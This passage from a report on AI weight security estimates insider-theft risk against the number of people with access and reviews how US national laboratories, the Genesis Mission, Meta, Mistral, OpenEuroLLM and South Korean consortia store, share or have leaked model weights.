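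Ding's case came after the China Initiative but raised the same concern. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Ding's convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, but prosecutors failed to establish in court that his business plans in China showed an intention to help its government. An employer that vets staff for links to foreign states can make the same mistaken inference with much less evidence, and no judge would review its decision.

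Supporters of vetting can fairly point out that Quan and Ding both had relevant outside roles. An employer can reasonably ask about such roles if it asks everyone, whatever their nationality. But if an honest omission can end a career, researchers have a reason to hide old ties, and the institute learns less.

### Why fewer people with access can matter more than better screening

Suppose that n people can copy a model's weights, and that each has the same chance p of doing so without permission in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not is 1 − p. If the people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

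risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the effect of cutting access from 200 people to 20. The values of p are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate.

| Yearly chance per person | Risk with 200 people | Risk with 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 86.6% | 18.2% |

In the middle row, vetting that halved each person's chance of stealing would reduce the risk with 200 people from 18.1% to 9.5%. Vetting would have to prevent about nine in ten thefts to reduce the risk as much as cutting access to 20 people would. That seems optimistic, because checks at hiring would probably have missed both Quan and Ding. Large groups are a problem even when almost everyone is honest. If 160,000 people can open a file and each has a one-in-a-million chance of stealing it in a year, the yearly risk is about 15%.

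The formula leaves out the possibility that colleagues act together, and that a foreign service that knows only 20 people have access can concentrate on them. Even if that pressure made each of the 20 four times as likely to steal, at 0.4% a year, the risk would be 7.7%, less than half of the original 18.1%. The larger practical difficulty is counting n correctly, because it includes the computing centre's administrators and anyone else whose account can read the folder, as well as the people on the project's staff list.

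Cutting access can also hinder research, since researchers sometimes need the weights themselves to study or adapt a model. Many others only need to run the model, and the kind of interface SL3 calls for is enough for that. Restricting access applies equally to all nationalities and requires no questions about anyone's family. It also helps protect the weights if someone steals an honest employee's account.

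The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked two technical protections for weights among the ten most important priorities in AI security. Chips that protect the weights while the model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold them came eighth. Vetting staff for sensitive AI work was on the wider agenda but not in the top ten for importance. Technical protection and vetting work best together, because an institute that lets only 20 people access the weights can check each of them more carefully and needs to ask far fewer people intrusive questions.

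## The US Department of Energy laboratories as holders of AI models

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. They have protections that most state-backed developers lack: armed guards, staff with security clearances, and networks with no connection to the internet. Others, such as Argonne, mainly do open science and give outside researchers accounts on their supercomputers.

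The laboratories hold scientific models that they build themselves, and Los Alamos also hosts a closed model for OpenAI. The department is connecting the laboratories to hundreds of partners through a programme called the Genesis Mission. Protection varies widely. OpenAI's model is on a classified network, while Argonne trains its models on a machine that outside researchers also use.

### Models that the laboratories build or help to train

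Argonne is developing AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science named after its supercomputer, Aurora. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes plans for models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, trained on general text, code and scientific data. Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025) presents it as an internally funded project that could lead to a scientific assistant. One early version, AuroraGPT-7B-2T, has 7 billion parameters and, judging by its name, was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

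That was a small job for Aurora. The machine has 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each, and each GPU can do up to 4.58 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 16-bit formats, according to *AERIS* (2025), which describes an Argonne model of the Earth system. Aurora's top speed is therefore about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. If it sustains a tenth of that, the whole machine would need:

- for the 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT: 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² calculations, or about eight hours
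- for a model like the larger Apertus: about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 25 days

Outside teams have used Aurora for larger models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes one with 220 billion parameters, which ran on up to 6,144 GPUs, less than a tenth of the machine. In 16-bit format, its weights would take up 440 gigabytes. The team thanked Argonne for access to Aurora, so a laboratory's storage can contain large checkpoints that belong to somebody else. Companies use the laboratories' supercomputers too. The startup Atomic Canyon needed more GPUs than it had, so it trained its own model from scratch on Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

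Argonne opened its Aurora supercomputer to researchers across the world in January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025). This gives Aurora the same basic weakness as the European centres that intruders entered in 2020.

The weights an intruder could steal are probably of limited value so far. Argonne runs a service that lets researchers query AuroraGPT and several models whose weights are free to download, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026). A 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT would add little to what anyone can already download, but a 400-billion-parameter version trained on unpublished scientific data might be worth more.

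The department is also supporting Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for science that the startup Arcee AI is building partly from the department's scientific collections. Material enters the training data only after the department has reviewed it for release. That review is the most important safeguard for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

### OpenAI's weights on Venado

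In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the three weapons laboratories to share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and that the partners would selectively review uses in nuclear security.

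In May 2025, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Delivering the weights by hand rules out interception over the internet, but it does not protect them at either end, where someone has to copy them onto the drives and off again. Every new version of the model needs another delivery.

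Venado first ran the model for a broad range of research. Los Alamos then moved the machine to a classified network so that staff could use it for weapons work, such as studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running there. Scientists at all three laboratories query it from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. They don't need the weight file for that, so the arrangement resembles the restricted interface that RAND recommends at SL3. Venado's administrators can probably access the file, and their number is not public.

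Demand was high from the start. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the model. A year into the partnership, the laboratory reported in a headline that use had increased.

By late 2026, o3 was no longer an attractive target for theft. It came out in April 2025, and open-weight models have probably caught up with it since. A thief would want any newer closed models OpenAI has delivered, or a version of o3 that the laboratories had trained further on weapons data.

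Los Alamos plans to bring frontier models and weapons work closer together. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026) reports that the lab's two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, should be operating in 2027 and 2028. Mission will run detailed weapons simulations and "frontier-scale AI models on a single platform", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mission Newsletter* (2026). An administrator of such a machine might be able to copy both the models and the simulations.

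### What the Genesis Mission order requires

In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump (2025) ordered the energy secretary on 24 November 2025 to build a platform from the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, federal scientific data and AI models. Companies, universities and other agencies are to use it alongside the laboratories.

The platform and outside collaborators must follow existing classification rules; the order creates no new ones. Collaborators must also comply with privacy and export-control law. A model trained on Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, would presumably have to stay on a classified system.

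The order requires the secretary to meet applicable standards for "supply chain security" but does not list them. An AI platform's supply chain includes chips, the software built into them, programming libraries and models trained by others. A hidden change to any of these could give an attacker access later. The order also requires provenance tracking for the first data and models on the platform, which is a record of where each came from. This record makes it easier to find every copy of a model that turns out to be compromised.

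The order's strongest language concerns outside users. The secretary must set "uniform and stringent" access procedures and cybersecurity standards for non-government collaborators who use the datasets, models or computers, and must ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for everyone who seeks access. But the order does not define those standards, which could require anything from a passport check to a full background investigation. The limits on vetting in other countries show how large that difference is. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order left open who could use the platform and how the department would vet them.

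The order omits some measures that matter for the security of weights. It sets no security level for stored models and no limit on how many people can copy one. The secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results, but is not required to report security incidents. The department could add all of this in its own rules, but an executive order cannot provide new money, so the department would have to pay for stricter rules from the same budget that funds research.

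### The Genesis Mission after one year

The programme had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by its first anniversary, with 20 federal agencies taking part, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project, Prometheus, has 32 partners and applies AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. The consortium through which companies and other organisations contribute grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 by late November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

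In October, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Credits usually buy time on a company's own machines or answers from its models. Researchers who spend them do not normally receive closed weights, so the pledge adds many users but perhaps few new places where someone could steal a frontier model.

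Many of the 369 institutions will hold no weights because they will only query existing models, and others will train small models for a single purpose. Some of those small models could still be worth protecting. The October awards announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) include a project at the University of Washington to build AI tools that design enzymes, and one at the University of California San Diego to expand the data available for training models of RNA structure. A specialised biological model may do something that no free language model can, and it may be stored on an ordinary university cluster. Sokhansanj and Arnold singled out biology as a field where tools for useful research could also lower the barriers to harm.

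*Genesis is sold as AI for science* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the programme's first public challenges included nuclear weapons work. The programme therefore covers both university teams that publish nearly everything and weapons designers who publish almost nothing.

Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting its scale. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft in November capped Genesis work in three offices at about $468 million. These figures do not list security spending separately.

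### Classified networks, research networks and cloud services

The weapons laboratories keep their classified systems on air-gapped networks, which have no physical connection to the internet. Data gets in or out only when somebody carries it on a drive or passes it through a specially controlled link. Their unclassified research networks connect to the internet, as any open supercomputer must. The laboratories also rent commercial cloud services for office work and some sensitive but unclassified research.

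| Environment | How users connect | Examples of models there | Who could probably copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped classified network | From approved computers at the weapons laboratories | OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Administrators, or someone who can get a drive in and out |
| Unclassified research network | Over the internet, with an account | AuroraGPT and outside teams' models on Aurora; Atomic Canyon's model on Frontier | The team that trained the model, administrators, and an intruder with either's credentials |
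| Commercial cloud | Through the provider's service | Sandia's separate instance of ChatGPT | Usually the provider's staff only |

Sandia National Laboratories set up its own copy of the *SandiaAI chat* service in its part of Microsoft's Azure cloud so that employees could ask sensitive unclassified questions. This setup protects the employees' questions. The provider is responsible for protecting the model weights, and Sandia's staff have no more access to them than an ordinary customer does.

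An air gap stops the attacks described so far at Fugaku and in Europe, because a stolen login key is useless to someone who can't reach the login page. But it doesn't protect completely. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were offline, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. Getting a large file out is harder than getting a small program in, because a person or a device has to carry it. Somebody with a clearance carried files out of Los Alamos this way in the 1990s.

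### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons codes

Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist charged in December 1999, worked in the division that designed nuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved files from the classified network to the unclassified one and copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. The files totaled roughly 800 megabytes and included programs that simulate a nuclear explosion, with the input files and physical data needed to run them.

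Lee's case is the closest historical parallel to an insider copying model weights. He was allowed to use the files, and he took a working tool rather than a description of one. The laboratory did not discover the tapes until 1999, while investigating him for something else. Lee said he had thrown away several of them, and investigators never found those, even after the FBI dug through the Los Alamos landfill. A model like Apertus is about 175 times larger than what he copied, but it now fits on a pocket-sized drive.

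The parallel is limited because someone who has model weights needs only suitable chips to use them. Making good use of a simulation code takes years of training in weapons physics, and building a weapon still requires plutonium or uranium.

Lee faced 59 counts, 39 of them under the Atomic Energy Act and carrying a possible life sentence. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. At a hearing in August 2000, the lead FBI agent admitted that he had testified incorrectly about Lee's conduct. The defence also showed that the files were under looser handling rules when Lee copied them, and that the government raised their classification only afterwards. In September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the rest. Judge James Parker apologised to him and said that senior officials had "embarrassed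 our entire nation".

Prosecutors never charged Lee with giving anything to another country. The original inquiry concerned a suspected Chinese theft of a warhead design, and Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said investigators had focused on Lee largely because of his ethnicity. The real security failure was that an employee acting alone could move files off the classified network and onto a tape. A rule requiring two people to approve any such transfer would have applied to everyone and worked regardless of Lee's intent.

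### Inspectors' findings on insiders and physical security

Los Alamos had not fully closed this route seven years later. In October 2006 police searching a trailer for drugs found classified documents and a USB drive belonging to a woman who had worked at the laboratory for a contractor. The following month, the department's Inspector General reported that Los Alamos had left ports open on classified computers that could be used to copy data, had left some of the computer racks unlocked, and had given some people access they weren't entitled to. Any of these faults would also have exposed a model's weights. The findings are 20 years old, and the laboratory has since changed its equipment and the company that manages it, so they are weak evidence about Venado, but they do show that an air-gapped computer can still have an open USB port.

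The department started a formal insider-threat programme in 2014. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme was still incomplete and made seven recommendations. Two offices shared responsibility for it, and the department did not make sure that employees were trained to recognise and report possible threats. It also had not clearly defined the duties of its contractors, which run nearly all the national laboratories and employ most of their staff. Even an incomplete programme is more than most universities have, and the department's cleared staff go through background investigations that many of the employers described in the previous section could not lawfully conduct.

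Guards can fail too. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and reached the outside of the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, where they painted slogans and waited for arrest. The Inspector General found broken cameras and "troubling displays of ineptitude" among those who should have responded to the alarms. Y-12 makes weapons components and is not one of the 17 laboratories, but it belongs to the same weapons complex.

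### Intrusions into the department's unclassified systems

Outsiders have broken into the department's unclassified systems many times. Records obtained by USA Today listed 1,131 attempted cyberattacks in the four years to October 2014. Of these, 159 succeeded, and in 53 cases the intruder gained full control of a machine. In a July 2013 attack, intruders took personal data on more than 104,000 people from a system that ran outdated software. The Inspector General concluded that the department had known about the weaknesses but not fixed them quickly enough. Later annual audits kept finding the same types of problem at some sites, especially missing updates and poor control of user accounts.

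The best-known recent case began on 18 July 2025, when intruders exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They got into department systems, including some at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's agency overseeing the weapons laboratories. The department said that the attack affected very few systems and that its wide use of Microsoft's cloud limited the damage, since only servers that customers ran themselves had the flaw. Bloomberg reported no known loss of classified information.

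Microsoft attributed the wider SharePoint attacks to three groups based in China and described two of them as state actors. It did not say which group, if any, had breached the NNSA. The attackers could also copy a server's cryptographic keys and use them to get back in after its owner had installed the patch. RIKEN faced the same problem with its users' stolen login keys.

In October 2025 the trade publication CSO reported that intruders had used SharePoint flaws to breach the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. Its sources disagreed about whether the intruders were Russian or Chinese. Hackers have also breached a rented system, stealing personal data on about 45,000 people in November 2023 from a cloud-based personnel system used by Idaho National Laboratory, which now leads the Prometheus project.

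None of these incidents involved a reported theft of model weights or entry into a classified network. They suggest that the barrier between the department's classified and unclassified systems has held better than the outer defences, which is reassuring for o3 on Venado but much less so for a checkpoint on an unclassified machine.

### The dispute over foreign visitors

Foreign scientists make up a large part of the laboratories' research community. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, access to their sites, information or technology in the 2023 financial year. Congress has since barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, unless the department grants a waiver. The ban took effect in April 2025.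 Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a similar rule for all the national laboratories.

Supporters of a wider ban can point to a 2022 report by Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence on such risks. The report identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China to do research, some of it military. Most of them had probably broken no law, and the knowledge a scientist takes home is hard to separate from ordinary training. Opponents answer that open laboratories such as Argonne depend on foreign researchers, whose visits already require a review and who would take their skills elsewhere if banned.

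A rule about visits leaves much of the risk to model weights in place, because a researcher with an Aurora account, or a thief with that researcher's key, can log in without visiting Illinois. Keeping foreign citizens out of a building is useful only if the laboratory limits remote accounts as carefully. Those limits need to cover Americans too, since Lee was an American citizen.

### Whether partnerships make the laboratories less safe

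The fullest argument that they do is *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and written by Jacob Wentz, a research intern there. The paper covers the laboratories' cooperation with AI companies in general and does not discuss the Genesis Mission.

Wentz argues that each new partner and cloud connection gives an attacker another way in. As the weapons laboratories become harder to enter, attackers have more reason to go after companies and universities that hold the same data with weaker protection. He cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and hijacked cloud accounts to collect data from important targets.

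Wentz also worries that American officials could mistake the theft of a company's AI model for an attempt to scout the nuclear arsenal. Model training, data preparation and scientific computing often take place on less restricted systems near the weapons work, and a spy who wanted only the model might enter one of them. If officials misread the intrusion, they could retaliate much more strongly than they would over commercial theft. Wentz notes that this possibility might deter some attackers.

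Wentz's point about partners is well supported. Intruders got into Fireworks AI and AIST through outside providers, and the Idaho theft also involved one. The point applies even more to the Genesis Mission, which has 369 institutions, than to the partnerships with a few AI companies that Wentz had in mind.

The point about escalation is more speculative, since Wentz gives no example of a commercial theft that officials mistook for nuclear spying. The 2025 SharePoint attacks offer a partial test. They reached the nuclear agency, and Microsoft quickly blamed groups in China, but the US government did not publicly treat them as a nuclear provocation. However, the damage was small, and the same flaw had affected organisations around the world, which made a special interest in nuclear weapons less likely. An intrusion into a single machine that held both weapons simulations and a frontier model,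 as Mission will, would be harder to interpret.

However, the copy of o3 at Los Alamos was probably harder to steal than the copies that OpenAI and Microsoft used to serve the public, so a sensible thief would have targeted one of those instead. Thiergart estimates that most frontier companies were still short of a solid SL3 when the briefcases reached Los Alamos in May 2025. Los Alamos already had guards, cleared staff and a completely isolated network. Such isolation is one of RAND's measures for SL5, though it does not by itself put Venado at SL5.

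Even a well-guarded copy adds some risk, because it gives thieves another target and gives people at the weapons laboratories access they would not otherwise have. The added risk at Venado is probably small, and most of it comes from insiders. It may be larger at Aurora or at a university in the Genesis Mission, because the guards and clearances at Los Alamos do not protect a checkpoint stored in another state.

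Wentz recommends that outside researchers need approval and an identity check to use the laboratories' data, and that the most sensitive information never leave the laboratories. The department could treat weights the same way. Argonne's service already lets researchers across the country use models that stay on its own computers, and a closed scientific model could run behind the same kind of interface. Some partners would still need the weights, for example to retrain a model on private data. The department could then ask each of these partners to show how many people can copy the weights, which is less work than inspecting all 369 institutions.

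## Leaks through partners: LLaMA, Mistral and the training consortium

Some partners need a copy of a model's weights to do their work, and two of the best-known leaks began with copies that developers had shared. In early 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA models, and someone put them online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a model that the French company had provided for early testing.

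A training consortium, in which many institutions build a model together, can give many people this kind of access. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium with EU funding, has had little to lose from a leak so far because it published its first model's checkpoints during training. South Korea's national teams compete with each other, so an early leak could harm them more.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as four models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their latest models only through a website or a programming interface. Meta instead let researchers download the weights if it approved their applications, case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from others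 who already have it, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page.

The number of people with access made a leak likely. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. If it had approved only 1,000 people, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting the files, the formula for insider risk gives a 63% chance of at least one leak. No one has publicly identified the person responsible.

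Meta defended its approach, saying it shared such models so that researchers could help evaluate them. Later that month it had GitHub take down a program that downloaded the leaked weights, which made the weights slightly harder to find but could not retrieve copies people already had. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of the release, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies (Hawley, 2023). In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta largely gave up restricting access and published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses.

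### The Mistral model called "miqu"

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and links to it spread on 4chan. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early testers found that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company often released models with little announcement.

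Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was watermarked with a hidden mark and quantised, meaning that Mistral had rounded its parameters to save space.

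Mistral did not publicly demand the model's removal. Mensch apparently opened a thread on the model's Hugging Face page titled *Might consider attribution*. Most of the replies were jokes, but one commenter called the model stolen and said such leaks were why people stopped contributing to open-source projects. Mistral did not name the customer or say whether the watermark had helped to find the employee. Its mild response made sense for an old model that it had already shared with several customers.

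Mistral's next known loss was a theft by outsiders, which stricter rules for customers would not have prevented. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit, a package of ready-made code for programmers, and said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

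### OpenEuroLLM's partners and computers

OpenEuroLLM is a separate project from EuroLLM, though the two have worked together on training data. It has 20 partners, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The partners include the universities of Oslo, Helsinki and Turku, research institutes such as Jülich, and companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn, as OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* shows. Hajič counted five European supercomputing centres among them.

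In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers. Its software also supports three others.

| Machine | Where it is | In the 2025 computing grant | In the shared software setup | In the evaluation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leonardo | Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jupiter | Jülich, Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
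| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | Yes | No | No |
| JUWELS | Jülich, Germany | No | Yes | No |
| JURECA | Jülich, Germany | No | No | Yes |
| Snellius | Netherlands | No | No | Yes |

The last column comes from OpenEuroLLM's *oellm-cli*, a program that runs the same tests on different machines. Testing a model on a machine requires a copy of its weights there. Up to seven machines at five centres could therefore hold a given checkpoint, though OpenEuroLLM may never have used all seven for one model. JUWELS and JURECA were among the machines that closed during the 2020 break-ins.

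*Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's plan to keep a main collection of training data on LUMI and mirror it automatically to the other centres with rsync, a standard program that copies only what has changed. The collection held about 110 terabytes in July 2025, and every user of the machines can read it, including people outside the project.

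There seems to be no comparable public description for checkpoints. The same tools could move them, but the team didn't need a private route for its first model, Prelude 9B. It uploaded checkpoints to Hugging Face during training, where anyone, including partners, could download them.

Prelude has 9.1 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. According to OpenEuroLLM, training took 1,192,093 steps, and the software saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps. That makes 496 checkpoints of 18.2 gigabytes each, which would take up about 9 terabytes if the team kept them all, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. In late 2026 the consortium released the finished base model with its training data, code and logs, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. The consortium's next model will have 32 billion parameters.

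### Who can read the consortium's checkpoints

OpenEuroLLM gives its researchers a standard set of folders for each supercomputer. It gives each user a separate folder for evaluation results and job records, and marks the checkpoint folders "Shared across users". This lets one researcher continue another's work without asking for a file, but a thief with any team member's login could probably copy every checkpoint on that machine.

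Access also depends on each centre's own settings. CINECA's *File Systems and Data Management* sets out the rules for Leonardo, which CINECA operates. In a project's main storage area, everyone on the project can read and write. Personal folders there are private at first, but the owner can open them to colleagues with one command. OpenEuroLLM's standard setup puts its Leonardo folders in a different area, scratch, which is for temporary files. CINECA contradicts itself about scratch, telling users in one place that nobody else can read their files there by default and in another that everyone can. This hardly matters for Prelude, but a team with a secret checkpoint would need to check the settings itself.

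OpenEuroLLM has published little about security. *OELLM's Deliverables* lists 11 reports and releases up to January 2028, none of them about security. The closest thing to a confidentiality rule is in *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025), which requires partners to give each other 30 days' notice before publishing, to avoid conflicts over intellectual property or confidential material. The strategy is marked "Sensitive", but the consortium has posted it on its public website. It also commits the project to releasing intermediate checkpoints, so it is reasonable that there is no plan to keep them secret.

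According to the Polish government, the EU programme that funds OpenEuroLLM can exclude foreign-controlled organisations from a call for proposals for security reasons, or admit them on conditions. OpenEuroLLM's call evidently did not exclude all of them, since an American-owned company co-leads the project. Such a rule would restrict who joins a consortium but would not limit how many people inside it can copy the weights.

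### South Korea's competing teams

The South Korean government launched a contest between separate consortia in June 2025 and chose five teams to build Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that groups led by those three companies remained by August 2026. The government expects to pick two finalists in February 2027.

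The teams have published earlier models, but each has reason to hide its next one from its rivals. In the August round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judges for 35 and users for 25. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026) reported that the gap between first and last place was only 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 among the experts and 5 among users. With scores this close, a team could gain from studying a competitor's unreleased checkpoint. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported that the startup Motif Technologies objected to its elimination because its model had scored 47 on a widely used index, while those of the three remaining teams scored between 31 and 37.

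Little public information exists on how these teams share or guard their weights. Rivalry probably keeps checkpoints from passing between teams, but each team is a consortium. SK Telecom credited its partner companies and institutions for its success in August, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. Its latest model has 688 billion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes in 16-bit format, so partners would be less likely to keep casual copies of it than of Prelude. Outside judges gain access to the weights only if they receive the files, and experts and users can test a model just as well through an interface.

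*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier models in March 2027. Leaks may then matter more if the developers keep the weights closed, because a leak would release weights that nobody could download legally.

### Counting readers and copies

An invented consortium shows how quickly access grows. It has as many partners as OpenEuroLLM, but all the other figures are made up:

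1. Each of the 20 partners gives five people permission to read the weights: 20 × 5 = 100 accounts.
2. Two outside organisations evaluate the model, with three people each. That makes 106 readers.
3. The team keeps one checkpoint from each of three stages: general training, instruction training and safety training. Four supercomputers each store all three, which makes 12 copies.
4. Every partner and evaluator also downloads the latest checkpoint to its own server. That adds 22 copies, for a total of 34 at 26 sites.
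5. Each site has two administrators who can read any file, which adds 52 people.

Altogether 158 people can copy the weights, but the project's staff list includes only 100 of them. The table compares this with two stricter arrangements, in which the consortium keeps everything on one controlled server at the centre that trained the model. The last column again uses an assumed 0.1% chance that each person leaks the weights in a year.

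| Arrangement | Sites | Copies | Readers | Administrators | Yearly chance of an insider leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone downloads | 26 | 34 | 106 | 52 | 14.6% |
| One server, and all readers can open the files | 1 | 3 | 106 | 2 | 10.2% |
| One server, eight people can open the files, and the rest only query the model | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1.0% |

Moving to one server cuts the copies from 34 to 3, but 106 people can still read the weights, and any of them can make a new copy. The chance of an insider leak falls only because there are fewer administrators. It falls much further when most members can use the model without opening the file. The single server also gives intruders one place to attack instead of 26, an effect the last column doesn't include.

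OpenEuroLLM has not published how many people can read its model weights. The Genesis Mission's consortium in the United States has more members than OpenEuroLLM, but many of them do not need a shared set of weights.

### What an early leak costs when publication is planned

Someone who steals a model three weeks before its developer publishes it has the file only three weeks earlier than everyone else. For most state-backed developers in this field, a leak of a nearly finished model would therefore give the thief very little lasting advantage, though it can still do harm in other ways.

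A model may leak before its developer has finished testing it. Unfinished refusal training is a fairly small loss, because people can strip refusals out of published weights anyway, and OpenEuroLLM released Prelude with no safety training at all and a warning not to use it as a chatbot. Losing the option not to publish is worse. For example, a team whose final tests show that a model gives real help with biological weapons might withhold it or retrain it without the dangerous material, but neither step would keep the original model out of circulation if it had already leaked.

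The weights may also contain private data. Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word, so a checkpoint trained on a hospital's records or a company's files could expose them. A developer that finds such text before release can remove it from the training data and retrain. This risk is small for Prelude because its training data are also public.

The timing of a leak matters most to competitors and companies. A Korean team could lose an advantage over its rivals just before the February decision, and a startup could lose its first few months of sales. An early copy may also circulate without its licence, documentation or developer's name, which was apparently the concern behind Mensch's request for attribution. Publicly funded researchers would lose some credit but would keep the model and what they learned from building it.

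### Controls that suit joint work

Members of OpenEuroLLM describe the benefits of working together mainly in terms of cost and access. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes next step* emphasises that shared data on LUMI and Leonardo saves institutions from repeating each other's work. In *OpenEuroLLM*, the Finnish computing centre CSC expects small companies and public bodies to get models that are cheap to adapt. The project also wants to avoid depending on any single supercomputer. That aim conflicts directly with keeping weights in one place, but it is a reasonable priority for a project that still lacks enough computing time for its final models.

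Watermarking can suit a developer that has to hand out copies. The developer gives each recipient a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked file can be traced to whoever received it. Mistral has not described its method, but a simple one would work like this:

1. Number the recipients. Five binary digits are enough for 20 partners, since 2⁵ = 32.
2. For each digit, secretly pick a large group of parameters. Raise them all very slightly if the digit is 1, and lower them if it is 0.
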